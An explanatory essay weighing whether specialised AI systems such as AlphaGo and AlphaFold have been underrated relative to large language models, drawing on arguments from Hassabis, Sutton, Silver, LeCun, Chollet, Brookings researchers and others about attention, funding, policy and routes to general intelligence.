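# Whether AlphaGo and AlphaFold show that AI progress outside large language models has been underrated

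## The two systems, chatbots, and what "underrated" means

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold is a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London owned by Google, built both. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold finished far ahead of its rivals in a blind test of protein structure prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that this version's typical error was less than the width of a carbon atom.

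Neither program can hold a conversation, and some researchers and commentators think AI of this kind gets too little credit as a result. They argue that the public and investors equate AI with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and so overlook the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, says that chatbots now "define modern AI in the minds of users and investors", while protein folding and the screening of molecules for new drugs have slipped "out of the spotlight", at least for now. Whether the complaint is fair depends on facts about the technology and on what "underrated" means, which people rarely define.

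### What the systems share with chatbots

AlphaGo takes in a position on a Go board and outputs a move. AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino-acid sequence, along with related sequences, and outputs the coordinates of its atoms. Neither can take questions in English, whereas a chatbot works entirely through language. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a model that interacts "in a conversational way" and can answer follow-up questions.

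AlphaGo, AlphaFold and chatbots are all built on neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on the neurons in a brain. The network takes in numbers that represent, say, the stones on a board or the pixels of a photograph. Each layer transforms what it receives from the layer before, and the last layer produces an answer. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. Developers give the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so that the next output is a little less wrong. In a network for photographs, the early layers may end up detecting edges and the later ones faces, although no programmer wrote rules for either.

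A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should assign a high probability to "Paris". It writes answers by repeating this kind of prediction. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and to reason in steps before answering. A chatbot is the product that a company builds on top of the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

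Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Go provides a score automatically because somebody wins, and AlphaGo improved by playing against copies of itself. Conversation has no such score, so OpenAI had to make one. People ranked several possible replies to the same message, a second model learned from those rankings how to grade replies, and its grades became the reward for ChatGPT. When ACM (2025), the main professional society for computing, gave its Turing Award to two pioneers of reinforcement learning, it named AlphaGo's victories as the method's most prominent example and ChatGPT as the next, which makes it somewhat harder to see the two as rival kinds of AI.

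The last term is the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) developed at Google for translating text and described in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading networks of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another, which slowed training and made it hard to connect words that were far apart. A transformer can use information from every part of the input when it processes any one part. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses these to average the values. When it processes "bank" in "the boat drifted towards the bank", it can therefore give "boat" a large weight and "the" almost none. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, the larger version beat every earlier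 system on a standard English-to-German test.

Modern LLMs are transformers, and AlphaFold 2 contains transformer parts that Jumper and colleagues adapted to the geometry of proteins. AlphaGo predates the transformer. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it combined one kind of network to select moves, another to evaluate positions, and a search through possible continuations.

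AlphaGo and AlphaFold differ from a chatbot mostly in scope. They are specialised systems, built and trained for one kind of task, while an LLM is a general model that people use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each one. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, calls the laboratory's scientific models "highly specialized" (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). But Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor that also covers DNA, RNA and potential drugs, as general-purpose AI, because researchers can adapt models like it to several tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing new peptides. Both labels are defensible, but AlphaFold 3's tasks all involve molecules, so in a comparison with chatbots it belongs on the specialised side.

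### A short timeline

- November 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind.
- January 2014: Google confirmed that it was buying the company, for a reported $400 million to $500 million, according to the news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).
- March 2016: AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, which Koreans still remember, as Nam (2026), in *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match*, noted on the tenth anniversary.
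- June 2017: Google researchers published the transformer.
- May to July 2020: AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a test that takes place every two years and compares predicted protein structures with experimental ones that nobody has yet published.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- October 2024: Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024) announced.
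- Summer 2026: news came out that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Many of the members had moved on more than a year before, a spokesperson told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

Both breakthroughs came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AlphaGo's by more than six years. If people neglected this kind of AI before then, ChatGPT can't have been the cause.

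### Ratings and yardsticks

Calling something underrated means saying its rating is too low by some standard. People who argue about AlphaFold often have different ratings or standards in mind, so they end up arguing about different claims.

"Underrated" can refer to attention, meaning how much the press, the public and governments notice a technology; to money, meaning what investors and companies spend on it; or to expected progress, meaning how far people think it will go. A system can rate high on one of these and low on another. AlphaGo got plenty of attention in 2016, when over 200 million people watched the match by Hassabis's count. But before the match, people underrated it in the sense of expected progress. Hassabis writes that the win came a decade before many experts had thought possible, and Lee admits in *8 years later* that he had looked forward to an easy victory.

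A company can also attract a lot of money for reasons that have little to do with what it later achieves. *For Google a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) explained the purchase of DeepMind as a way for Google to predict what people want before they ask for it, with hockey scores and Ugg boots as the examples. DeepMind went on to produce its most famous results in Go and biology.

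People also judge progress by different measures. One is scientific value, where the opinions of scientists in the field matter a lot. The Yale cell biologist James Rothman called AlphaFold "a revolutionary advance in the history of protein research" when it won the Lasker Award, a leading prize for medical research (Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*).

Progress can also be measured by its economic value, either as private return, which is what an investor earns from a result, or as social return, which is what everyone together gains from it. DeepMind gives away its database of about 200 million predicted structures, so the social return on AlphaFold could be very large while the private return stays small. An investor who puts little money into such work may be judging their own interests well, even if society would be better off with more of it. Saying that the work gets "too little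 money" can therefore mean either that investors have made a mistake or that they have judged correctly and somebody else should pay for it.

The remaining yardstick, and the natural one for expectations, is what later happened. It can show whether people in 2015 expected too little of Go programs, but it is too early to tell whether people in 2026 expect too little of specialised systems. For now, the best available evidence on that is the track record and the direction of current work.

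Some evidence can also count on both sides of the comparison. The 2024 Nobel Prize is a sign of AlphaFold's scientific value, but it is also about as much recognition as a scientist can get, so at least one important group has rated AlphaFold very highly. It therefore matters whose rating is in question, because chemists, newspaper readers and venture capitalists can hold quite different views of the same program.

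AlphaFold 2 shows how a system can be both underrated and overrated. It may be underrated in that it gets less public attention than its scientific value warrants. According to Hassabis, more than 3 million researchers use the AlphaFold database, on problems from malaria vaccines to enzymes that break down plastic. Yet the columnist in Communications of the ACM writes that anyone at his university who mentions AI is almost certainly talking about generative AI, which produces text and images. This is one person's impression of one campus, so the conclusion depends on whether it holds more widely.

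Expectations of progress can also be judged against what later happened. In 2020 John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem. Randolph points out that this verdict covers one benchmark. Many proteins switch among several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to them. Moult now speaks of "a whole string of these problems" that remain open. Anyone who heard "solved" in 2020 and concluded that structural biology was nearly finished overrated AlphaFold's progress, even though their country may well have paid it too little attention.

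People who call specialised systems underrated usually mean underrated relative to chatbots, and they blame confusion about what AI is. A gap in attention doesn't prove this. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, roughly three hundred times the number of researchers who use the AlphaFold database. If attention simply followed the number of users, chatbots would get nearly all of it even if nobody were confused about AI. The number of users is a poor measure of scientific value, since a single researcher with a good protein structure might help millions of patients. But supporters of the claim still need evidence that people are making a mistake, beyond the fact that people talk about ChatGPT a lot.

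### What the answer turns on

Whether progress outside LLMs has been underrated depends a good deal on how separate these systems are from LLMs. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general model, use some of the techniques that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo. If Gemini relies heavily on those techniques, then some of the money going into it is also a bet on AlphaGo's ideas, and it becomes hard to say what investors are neglecting. Hassabis has an interest in linking his most famous success to his company's main product, so the claim needs checking against how the systems work.

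The record of how people reacted and where the money went should count for more than anyone's impression of what colleagues talk about. It also has to cover more than one point in time, because a system can be famous for a month and then be forgotten for years.

How much credit the two systems deserve depends on what they delivered. Determining one protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins with structures determined this way at around 100,000, out of billions of known sequences. A tool that fills this gap is plainly valuable to biologists. Its effect on medicine so far is harder to judge, because a structure is a starting point for experiments and a long way from a treatment.

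For expected progress, the biggest issue is probably whether general models are replacing specialised ones. If they are, low expectations for specialised systems could be correct, however good AlphaFold was. Jumper's announcement in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, a company known for its LLMs, is consistent with this, but one person's career move is weak evidence. Hassabis thinks the deepest scientific breakthroughs will need general systems, but that these will use specialised tools, such as AlphaFold for predicting a protein's structure. Specialised systems would then remain in use, though general ones would get most of the credit.

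Finally, two successes may not be representative of the rest of AI. People talk about AlphaGo and AlphaFold because they worked, and both had unusually clear targets. A game of Go has a winner, and CASP compares each prediction with an experimental result. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose protein structure partly because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Many scientific problems have no such test, and specialised systems might be much less successful on those.

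## The case that progress outside language models is underrated

People who think the world undervalues systems like AlphaFold rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what several of them have written and said, it goes roughly like this:

1. Specialised systems have produced some of AI's greatest results, AlphaGo and AlphaFold among them.
2. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, journalists, investors and politicians have mostly talked about AI as if it meant chatbots.
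3. Because of this, specialised systems get less attention, less money and less thought from policymakers than their results warrant.
4. The imbalance does harm. Researchers and computing power that could have gone to other kinds of AI go to LLMs, and governments write rules that fit only one kind of AI.

Hardly anyone disputes that AlphaFold was a great result, and surveys and press counts can show what people talk about. The weakest part of the argument is the inference that money and effort are misplaced because attention is. Newspapers could write about chatbots every day while laboratories funded protein research generously. Specialised systems could also be short of money simply because a free database earns little.

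The argument has two versions that need different evidence. The science version is that specialised tools give the world more benefit per dollar than chatbots do. Someone can believe this without having a view on how to build general intelligence. The route version is that reinforcement learning or world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment changes) are a better path to general intelligence than LLMs.

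AlphaFold and AlphaGo support different versions of this argument. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, so its success is poor evidence for learning by trial and error. AlphaGo did learn partly by trial and error, but winning at Go has no direct medical benefit. It helped science indirectly, by convincing DeepMind's leaders that their methods were ready for scientific problems.

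### More benefit per dollar

The best-known advocate of the science version of this case is Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google's work on its Gemini language models. In 2024 he told the Financial Times that the money going into AI had brought hype and "maybe some grifting", as in cryptocurrency, and that this "clouds the science and the research" (Sloan, 2024, *Is AI the new crypto?*). He was talking about AI as a whole, not just chatbots, and he was worried that investors were too excited rather than that they were neglecting anything.

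Hassabis came much closer to the science version in an interview with The Guardian in early August 2025, which Crouse (2025) summarised on 5 August in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. He said that leading laboratories had systems comparable to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of flaws such as made-up facts. If he'd had his way, he said, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer ...". The journalist Cleo Abram read that remark back to him in spring 2026, and he stood by it, according to Versolexis's transcript.

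Hassabis said he had instead wanted scientists to work together in something like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and slowly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability. This might have taken a decade or two longer, but they would have built "many types of AlphaFolds" along the way, giving people new medicines, materials and energy sources before AGI arrived. He made a similar point about climate technology in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, saying the AI industry "needs to be doing more".

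Hassabis regrets the priorities, but he doesn't claim that the commercial race has been bad overall. He told Abram that it has sped up progress, that the public now gets to use AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and that millions of users find faults that in-house testing would miss. His plan also needed every leading laboratory to hold back. A single company could have ended it by releasing a chatbot, and the methods were widely available, since by his own account transformers plus some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough for language.

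Hassabis gives no figures for what the world lost, but the blogger Dubach tries to supply some in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train and GPT-4 about $78 million. Given how many researchers use AlphaFold, that looks like very good value.

I would be cautious with this comparison, if only because it leaves out salaries, failed attempts and, above all, the data.

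Abram put the cost of determining a single protein structure by experiment at hundreds of thousands of dollars. About 100,000 proteins have been measured that way, which comes to $10 billion even at $100,000 each. DeepMind didn't have to pay for any of that, much as LLM developers didn't pay people to write most of their training text, so leaving out the cost doesn't make the comparison unfair to GPT-4. But the cost does matter for repeating AlphaFold's success in other fields, because many have no such collection of data and somebody would have to pay for one first.

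What AlphaFold achieved per dollar doesn't show how much additional spending would achieve. Dubach partly concedes this when he writes that the bottleneck for AI in science "was never money" and blames the choice of who works on what. If AlphaFold was so cheap to train, a shortage of chips is probably not what prevents more systems like it. His own best figures therefore weaken the complaint that LLMs take computing power away from science, but not the complaint that they take people away from it.

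Dubach argues that the boom has produced engineers who know how to tune chatbots, while drug discovery needs computational chemistry and molecular dynamics. That's a reasonable answer to anyone who expects chatbot talent to carry over to biology. But it weakens his own case that the boom diverted talent, because engineers who lack the skills to work on proteins weren't drawn away from that work. Hassabis is better evidence of diversion. Abram suggested that ChatGPT had pulled him from an almost exclusive focus on science into running all of Google's AI, including consumer products, and Hassabis replied that it felt that way from the inside too.

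Dubach has a stronger reply to the objection that chatbots fund the science. Google's advertising income supported DeepMind for years before ChatGPT existed, and AlphaFold 2 came out two years before ChatGPT, so a company could fund this kind of work without a chatbot to sell. Dubach compares DeepMind with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Bell Labs invented the transistor, then shrank after the government broke up the monopoly in 1984, but one laboratory's decline is weak evidence for a general rule about competition.

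### Policy built around one kind of AI

The policy part of the argument comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) collected data on more than 20,000 tasks from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on AI benchmarks. They sorted the tasks into domains such as vision, robotics, game-playing and medical diagnosis, and found that language models were one part of a much larger field. Kerry and Mishra write that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging are specialised models rather than general LLMs.

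They conclude from this that governments should plan sector by sector. A national strategy centred on LLMs "can crowd out investment" in vision, robotics and scientific machine learning, and can leave a country exposed if enthusiasm for LLMs cools. They also want regulators to recognise that a protein-folding system carries different risks from a text generator and needs different tests.

The 20,000 tasks show that AI is varied, but not that anyone neglects the parts outside language. If anything, researchers must have been busy in those areas to create so many benchmarks. Kerry and Mishra also give no figures for investment that LLMs have crowded out.

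Citing business surveys, Kerry and Mishra also concede that generative tools are "rapidly absorbing" work that specialised systems used to do, including facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. The gap between companies' use of AI in general and their use of generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. They think generative AI is becoming the front end, while specialised systems still do much of the work behind it. That may be right, but the shift could hurt their case, because a policy centred on general models makes more sense as those models take over more of this work.

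Their point about rules is stronger because it doesn't depend on any field being neglected. A test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice is no use for checking a weather-forecasting model, however well funded that field is.

### A better path to general intelligence

The fullest statement of the route version is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer who shared the Turing Award. The paper divides recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", reinforcement learning mastered Go, chess and video games, but its success didn't carry over from simulated problems with a clear score to messy real-life ones. In the "era of human data" that followed, LLMs trained on human text could do a far wider range of tasks, and the field "largely discarded" learning from experience.

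Silver and Sutton think the field lost the ability to discover things in the process. A model that learns by imitating people, and then from their grades, has trouble going beyond what people know, because a grader who can't see that a strange idea is good will mark it down. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is an example. By Hassabis's account, Go masters taught that playing there was a mistake, so a human grader would probably have penalised it. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, and the move helped it win the game.

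Their remedy is to let AI systems act in the world for long periods and learn from measurable consequences. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. A world model would let it plan by predicting how the user's sleep might change if it recommended a gym. The user would still set the goal, such as "improve my fitness". Another neural network would turn that goal into a combination of measurements, and adjust the combination when the user was unhappy with the results.

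As evidence they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and accept that the shift to experience "may have already started" within LLMs. This is a large concession, because if LLM developers are already adopting reinforcement learning, the remaining complaint is that they took too long. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with about $1 billion in reported funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

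Sutton goes further than the joint paper. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he argued that LLMs only mimic what people say. He said they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing shows whether an answer was right, and they don't learn from what happens after they answer. Patel objected that developers now do give LLMs goals through reinforcement learning, and that one such model had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is special because a computer can calculate the consequences of an assumption, while the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

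Patel then asked why researchers shouldn't start with an LLM and add experience on top. Most of the disagreement depends on the answer. Sutton agreed that this isn't a bad idea in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to others whose methods scale better, a pattern he described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

The history of Go programs fits his view, since AlphaGo started from human games and its successor AlphaZero did better without them. But a computer can play a hundred thousand games of Go against itself quickly and cheaply, while a drug trial, as Silver and Sutton themselves point out, can't be finished overnight. Where experience is slow and expensive, a head start from human knowledge should be worth much more than it was in Go.

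By 2026 Sutton had his own company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea. When he announced it, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so the criticism also covers the methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Sutton is less dismissive of LLMs than his reputation suggests. He puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

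Richard Sutton's account of discovery makes the boundary between language models and other AI even less clear. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argues that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work, and that ordinary generative AI does only the first. His examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, AlphaFold, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on an LLM. Claude Code qualifies because code either passes its tests or fails. Sutton's main distinction is therefore between systems that check their results and systems that don't, and an LLM with the right tools can check its results. AlphaFold is an odd example, since it learned mostly from structures that other people had found.

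Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, makes the case for world models. In his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" he argued that machines should learn how the world works largely by observing it, as young children do, and then plan by predicting the results of different actions. Such a system would predict a simplified description of what it will see next, keeping what matters for the decision and leaving out unpredictable, irrelevant details like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun has since founded a company to work on this.

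Supporters of the route version disagree about which route to take. Sutton told a Chinese AI conference in July 2026 that treating world models as low-level physics simulators was "extremely narrow" (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He wants a model that can answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun's simplified descriptions are also meant to avoid low-level detail, so their views may be closer than Sutton's criticism suggests. But a funder who wanted to correct the supposed neglect would still have to choose between quite different research programmes.

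François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said on Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that LLMs had drawn nearly everyone's effort away from other ideas. Both reasons are plausible, but the number of years is a guess, since nobody knows what researchers would have found otherwise.

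Hassabis doesn't seem to hold the route version. He told Axios that AGI could arrive within four years, a forecast that Axios says reflects his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical approach (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He does want to add AlphaGo-style search and planning to models like Gemini, the combination that Patel proposed and Sutton distrusts.

### What would change their minds

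Chollet has done the most to make his view testable. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each require working out a new rule from a few examples. LLMs did badly on it in mid-2024, but that December OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored about 76 per cent. Chollet called this an important advance, though he credited it to a search through possible chains of reasoning rather than to scaling up ordinary LLMs. He changed his mind about what the systems could do, but whether LLMs had been the wrong focus depends on whether o3 counts as an LLM.

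In January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use the existing kind of LLM as the central part of an AI system. He will have been wrong if leading systems are still built around LLMs in 2030, though people could dispute whether those LLMs are of "the existing kind".

Sutton asked in the Patel interview whether LLMs will run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience, but he set no deadline. In July 2026, he predicted that in eight years the industry would accept learning from experience as fully as it accepts LLMs now (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). That prediction is about opinion, and it could come true without settling the dispute. Patel noted that supporters of LLMs also expect most future computing to go into learning from experience, but with an LLM as the starting point. A clearer test would compare a general system that starts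 from human text with one that doesn't, on the same real-world tasks and with the same computing budget.

The science version has no agreed test. Hassabis didn't offer Abram one, and Kerry and Mishra don't name a result that would change their minds. A fair test would give similar sums to teams building specialised tools and teams using general models to work on the same scientific problems, then compare which produced more work that other scientists went on to use.

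## The case that it has had its due

Someone can agree that AlphaFold was a great achievement and still think the world has rated it about right. People argue for this view on the basis of recognition, use, generality, and whether AI outside LLMs is a single thing that anyone could underrate. If one of these arguments is wrong, the others can still hold. They also address different senses of "underrated", since recognition and use are mostly about attention, while generality is about expected progress.

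### Fast recognition

Chemists usually wait a long time for a Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* put the average wait in chemistry at 30 years over the decade to 2023. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that about 52 per cent of chemistry prizes after 1985 came more than 20 years after the discovery. Hassabis and Jumper waited four years from AlphaFold 2's win at CASP14, while the inventors of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, waited eight. Jumper, the youngest chemistry laureate in 70 years, said "I can't believe we're getting recognition this fast", as Nordic Life Science's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper* reports. The record for the chemistry prize is one year, according to Scientific American.

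AlphaGo drew worldwide attention in 2016, and some experts still treat it as a turning point. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, traces the "first rumblings" of today's AI to it. AlphaFold also kept scientists' attention after ChatGPT came out. Six months after that release, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called AlphaFold 2 the biggest success of AI in science so far.

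The best reply is that those who call specialised AI underrated are mostly complaining about the public, investors and politicians, not Nobel committees. The honours also went to two famous programs. DeepMind has used the AlphaGo approach to find faster sorting routines and better ways to multiply matrices, but probably few people outside computing could name the systems that found them.

The chatbot boom may also have helped AlphaFold win the prize. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry awarded to 3 scientists* (2024) opened with the remark that the Nobels "are embracing the AI hype", because the physics prize had gone to machine-learning pioneers the day before. Two prizes in one week are weak evidence of the boom's influence. But if it did help, the speed of the award is a weaker sign of what chemists thought of AlphaFold. ChatGPT's fame would also have helped AlphaFold get noticed,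 which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the complaint were right.

### How many people can use it

A lawyer and a baker can both get help with their work from ChatGPT, but neither can do much with a predicted protein structure, and a Go program is only useful to people who care about Go. Because relatively few people work with proteins, chatbots are likely to keep having more users than AlphaFold, and newspapers that write about what their readers use will keep writing more about chatbots.

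The way people use the word "AI" may also be reasonable. *Apparently, we've just invented AI* (2026), a post on the blog Intermittent Conjecture, points out that chess programs and voice-controlled phones existed by 2010, but the public didn't think of them as AI. ChatGPT was different because it could hold a fluent conversation on almost any topic, which is what people had always expected an artificial intelligence to do. The post accepts that in everyday usage "LLMs are AI and nothing before them was", but objects to the idea that AI is one single thing. On this account, the public isn't confused. It was also ignoring specialised systems long before chatbots drew attention away from them.

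In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the Cornell computer scientist Dean (2026) reviews the results DeepMind got from AlphaGo's successors outside games. A general version improved video compression at YouTube by about 4 per cent, and memory allocation on chips by about the same. Versions tailored to a single problem, such as chip layout or sorting, brought improvements of between 5 and 30 per cent. These are respectable engineering results, but each took its own project, whereas a general-purpose model is ready for thousands of tasks from the start.

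However, counting users misses most of the people who benefit from specialised systems. Someone watching YouTube benefits from better compression without knowing which program is responsible, and 4 per cent of YouTube's traffic is a large amount of video. Dubach adds that LLMs spread because they were good enough to sell as consumer products, which drew in competitors. That popularity shows what companies could sell quickly, but a government deciding which research to fund has other things to consider. The argument from use therefore explains newspaper coverage much better than it justifies a research budget.

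### "The Bitter Lesson"

The argument from generality usually starts with Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task, "by a large margin". The investor Sonya Huang called the essay "the bible of the field" when she interviewed him for Sequoia Capital.

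His explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if it won't. With a fixed amount of computing, the main way they can improve a program is to add what they know about the subject. This is satisfying and helps at first, but it tends to complicate the program in ways that stop it from benefiting when more computing becomes available.

Suppose that expert rules help a program as much as 16 times more computing would, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A rival program with a simple, general method and no built-in knowledge of the subject catches up after eight years. It then pulls ahead, because its method keeps improving with more computing and the expert rules don't.

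Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess:** a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- **Go:** the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition of learning through self-play.
- **Speech recognition:** in a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
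- **Vision:** neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen by hand.

He concludes that two kinds of method seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

AlphaZero fits this very well. Dean describes how DeepMind kept removing what was specific to Go: AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero used the same recipe for chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules. LLMs also seem to fit, since their developers don't program in any grammar and the models improve with more text and computing. When Patel told Sutton that people have used the essay to justify scaling up LLMs, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

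Both sides can cite the essay because "human knowledge" has two meanings. In most of Sutton's cases it means rules and features that researchers build in by hand, and LLMs contain very little of that. In the interview he also counts the text that LLMs learn from. But the speech recognisers he praises in the essay learned from "huge training sets", which were largely recordings that people had transcribed, so they would also rely on human knowledge by the standard he uses in the interview. The essay therefore supports LLM developers more than Sutton now does.

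People who think specialised systems have had their due say that the general route has already won. A member of a Chinese AI laboratory argues this in 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay prompted by news that Hassabis had stepped down as head of Google DeepMind that August. The essay cites the GPT models, the LLMs behind ChatGPT, as proof that language was a more general route than DeepMind's reinforcement learning, and says the two merged once OpenAI trained its models on human feedback.

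But Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow product. AlphaZero's method works for several games, but each trained player plays only one. The essay doesn't imply that a chatbot is worth more than a protein predictor. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next.

AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for those who think this progress has been underrated. DeepMind built knowledge of protein geometry into the network, so Sutton's pattern suggests that something simpler will eventually replace it. But that could take a long time, and biologists who need a structure this year can't wait for it.

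Another reply is that LLMs have only half of what made AlphaGo work. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, argued this in MIT Technology Review, and 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) covers his essay and the dispute that followed. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human expert playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The program chose it anyway because its search found that the move led to a good position. Graepel says that an LLM reasoning in steps is only predicting text for longer, with no separate mechanism to check the result. He adds that nobody can inspect what an LLM currently believes, that its knowledge and reasoning are not kept separate, and that it often makes up its explanations afterwards.

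David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all three complaints apply to people as well. Graepel answered that people do reason badly on their own, but much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that giving LLMs similar tools should then be enough. Duvenaud seems to have the stronger argument, because Graepel's own plan uses LLMs to propose the next step and to help judge the evidence, alongside a separate referee that scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes. The two mostly disagree about what to add to an LLM. Graepel's worry also applies most where answers are hard to check, as in medicine, and least in mathematics, where AI has already solved famous open problems.

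Patel later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects LLMs to reach AGI first, and then to build successors based on Sutton's vision. If so, investors are right to back LLMs now, but people who dismiss learning from experience still underrate it.

### Whether "AI outside LLMs" is one thing

AlphaGo and AlphaFold share a company and a prefix, but little else. Dean doesn't think AlphaFold descends from AlphaGo's ideas at all. Metavert's *AlphaFold vs AlphaGo* describes AlphaGo as a search system and AlphaFold 2 as a prediction system. AlphaFold 2 uses transformer parts, so its design is arguably closer to ChatGPT's than to AlphaGo's. People in the field also mix up AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The summary that 虎嗅网 printed lists the first AlphaFold as a success for reinforcement learning, although that system learned from measured structures.

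Other systems are borderline cases. VentureBeat reports that in November 2022 Meta used a language model to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins. The model had learned from amino-acid sequences instead of English, so it isn't an LLM in the usual sense, but the method is much the same.

Even laboratories that reject LLMs draw on the same resources as LLM developers. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system with "No pre-training. No imitation", according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Adshead (2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, yet it rents Nvidia chips from Google, which makes one of the leading LLMs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that four of the six "cofounders" it announced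 in September 2026 came from Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

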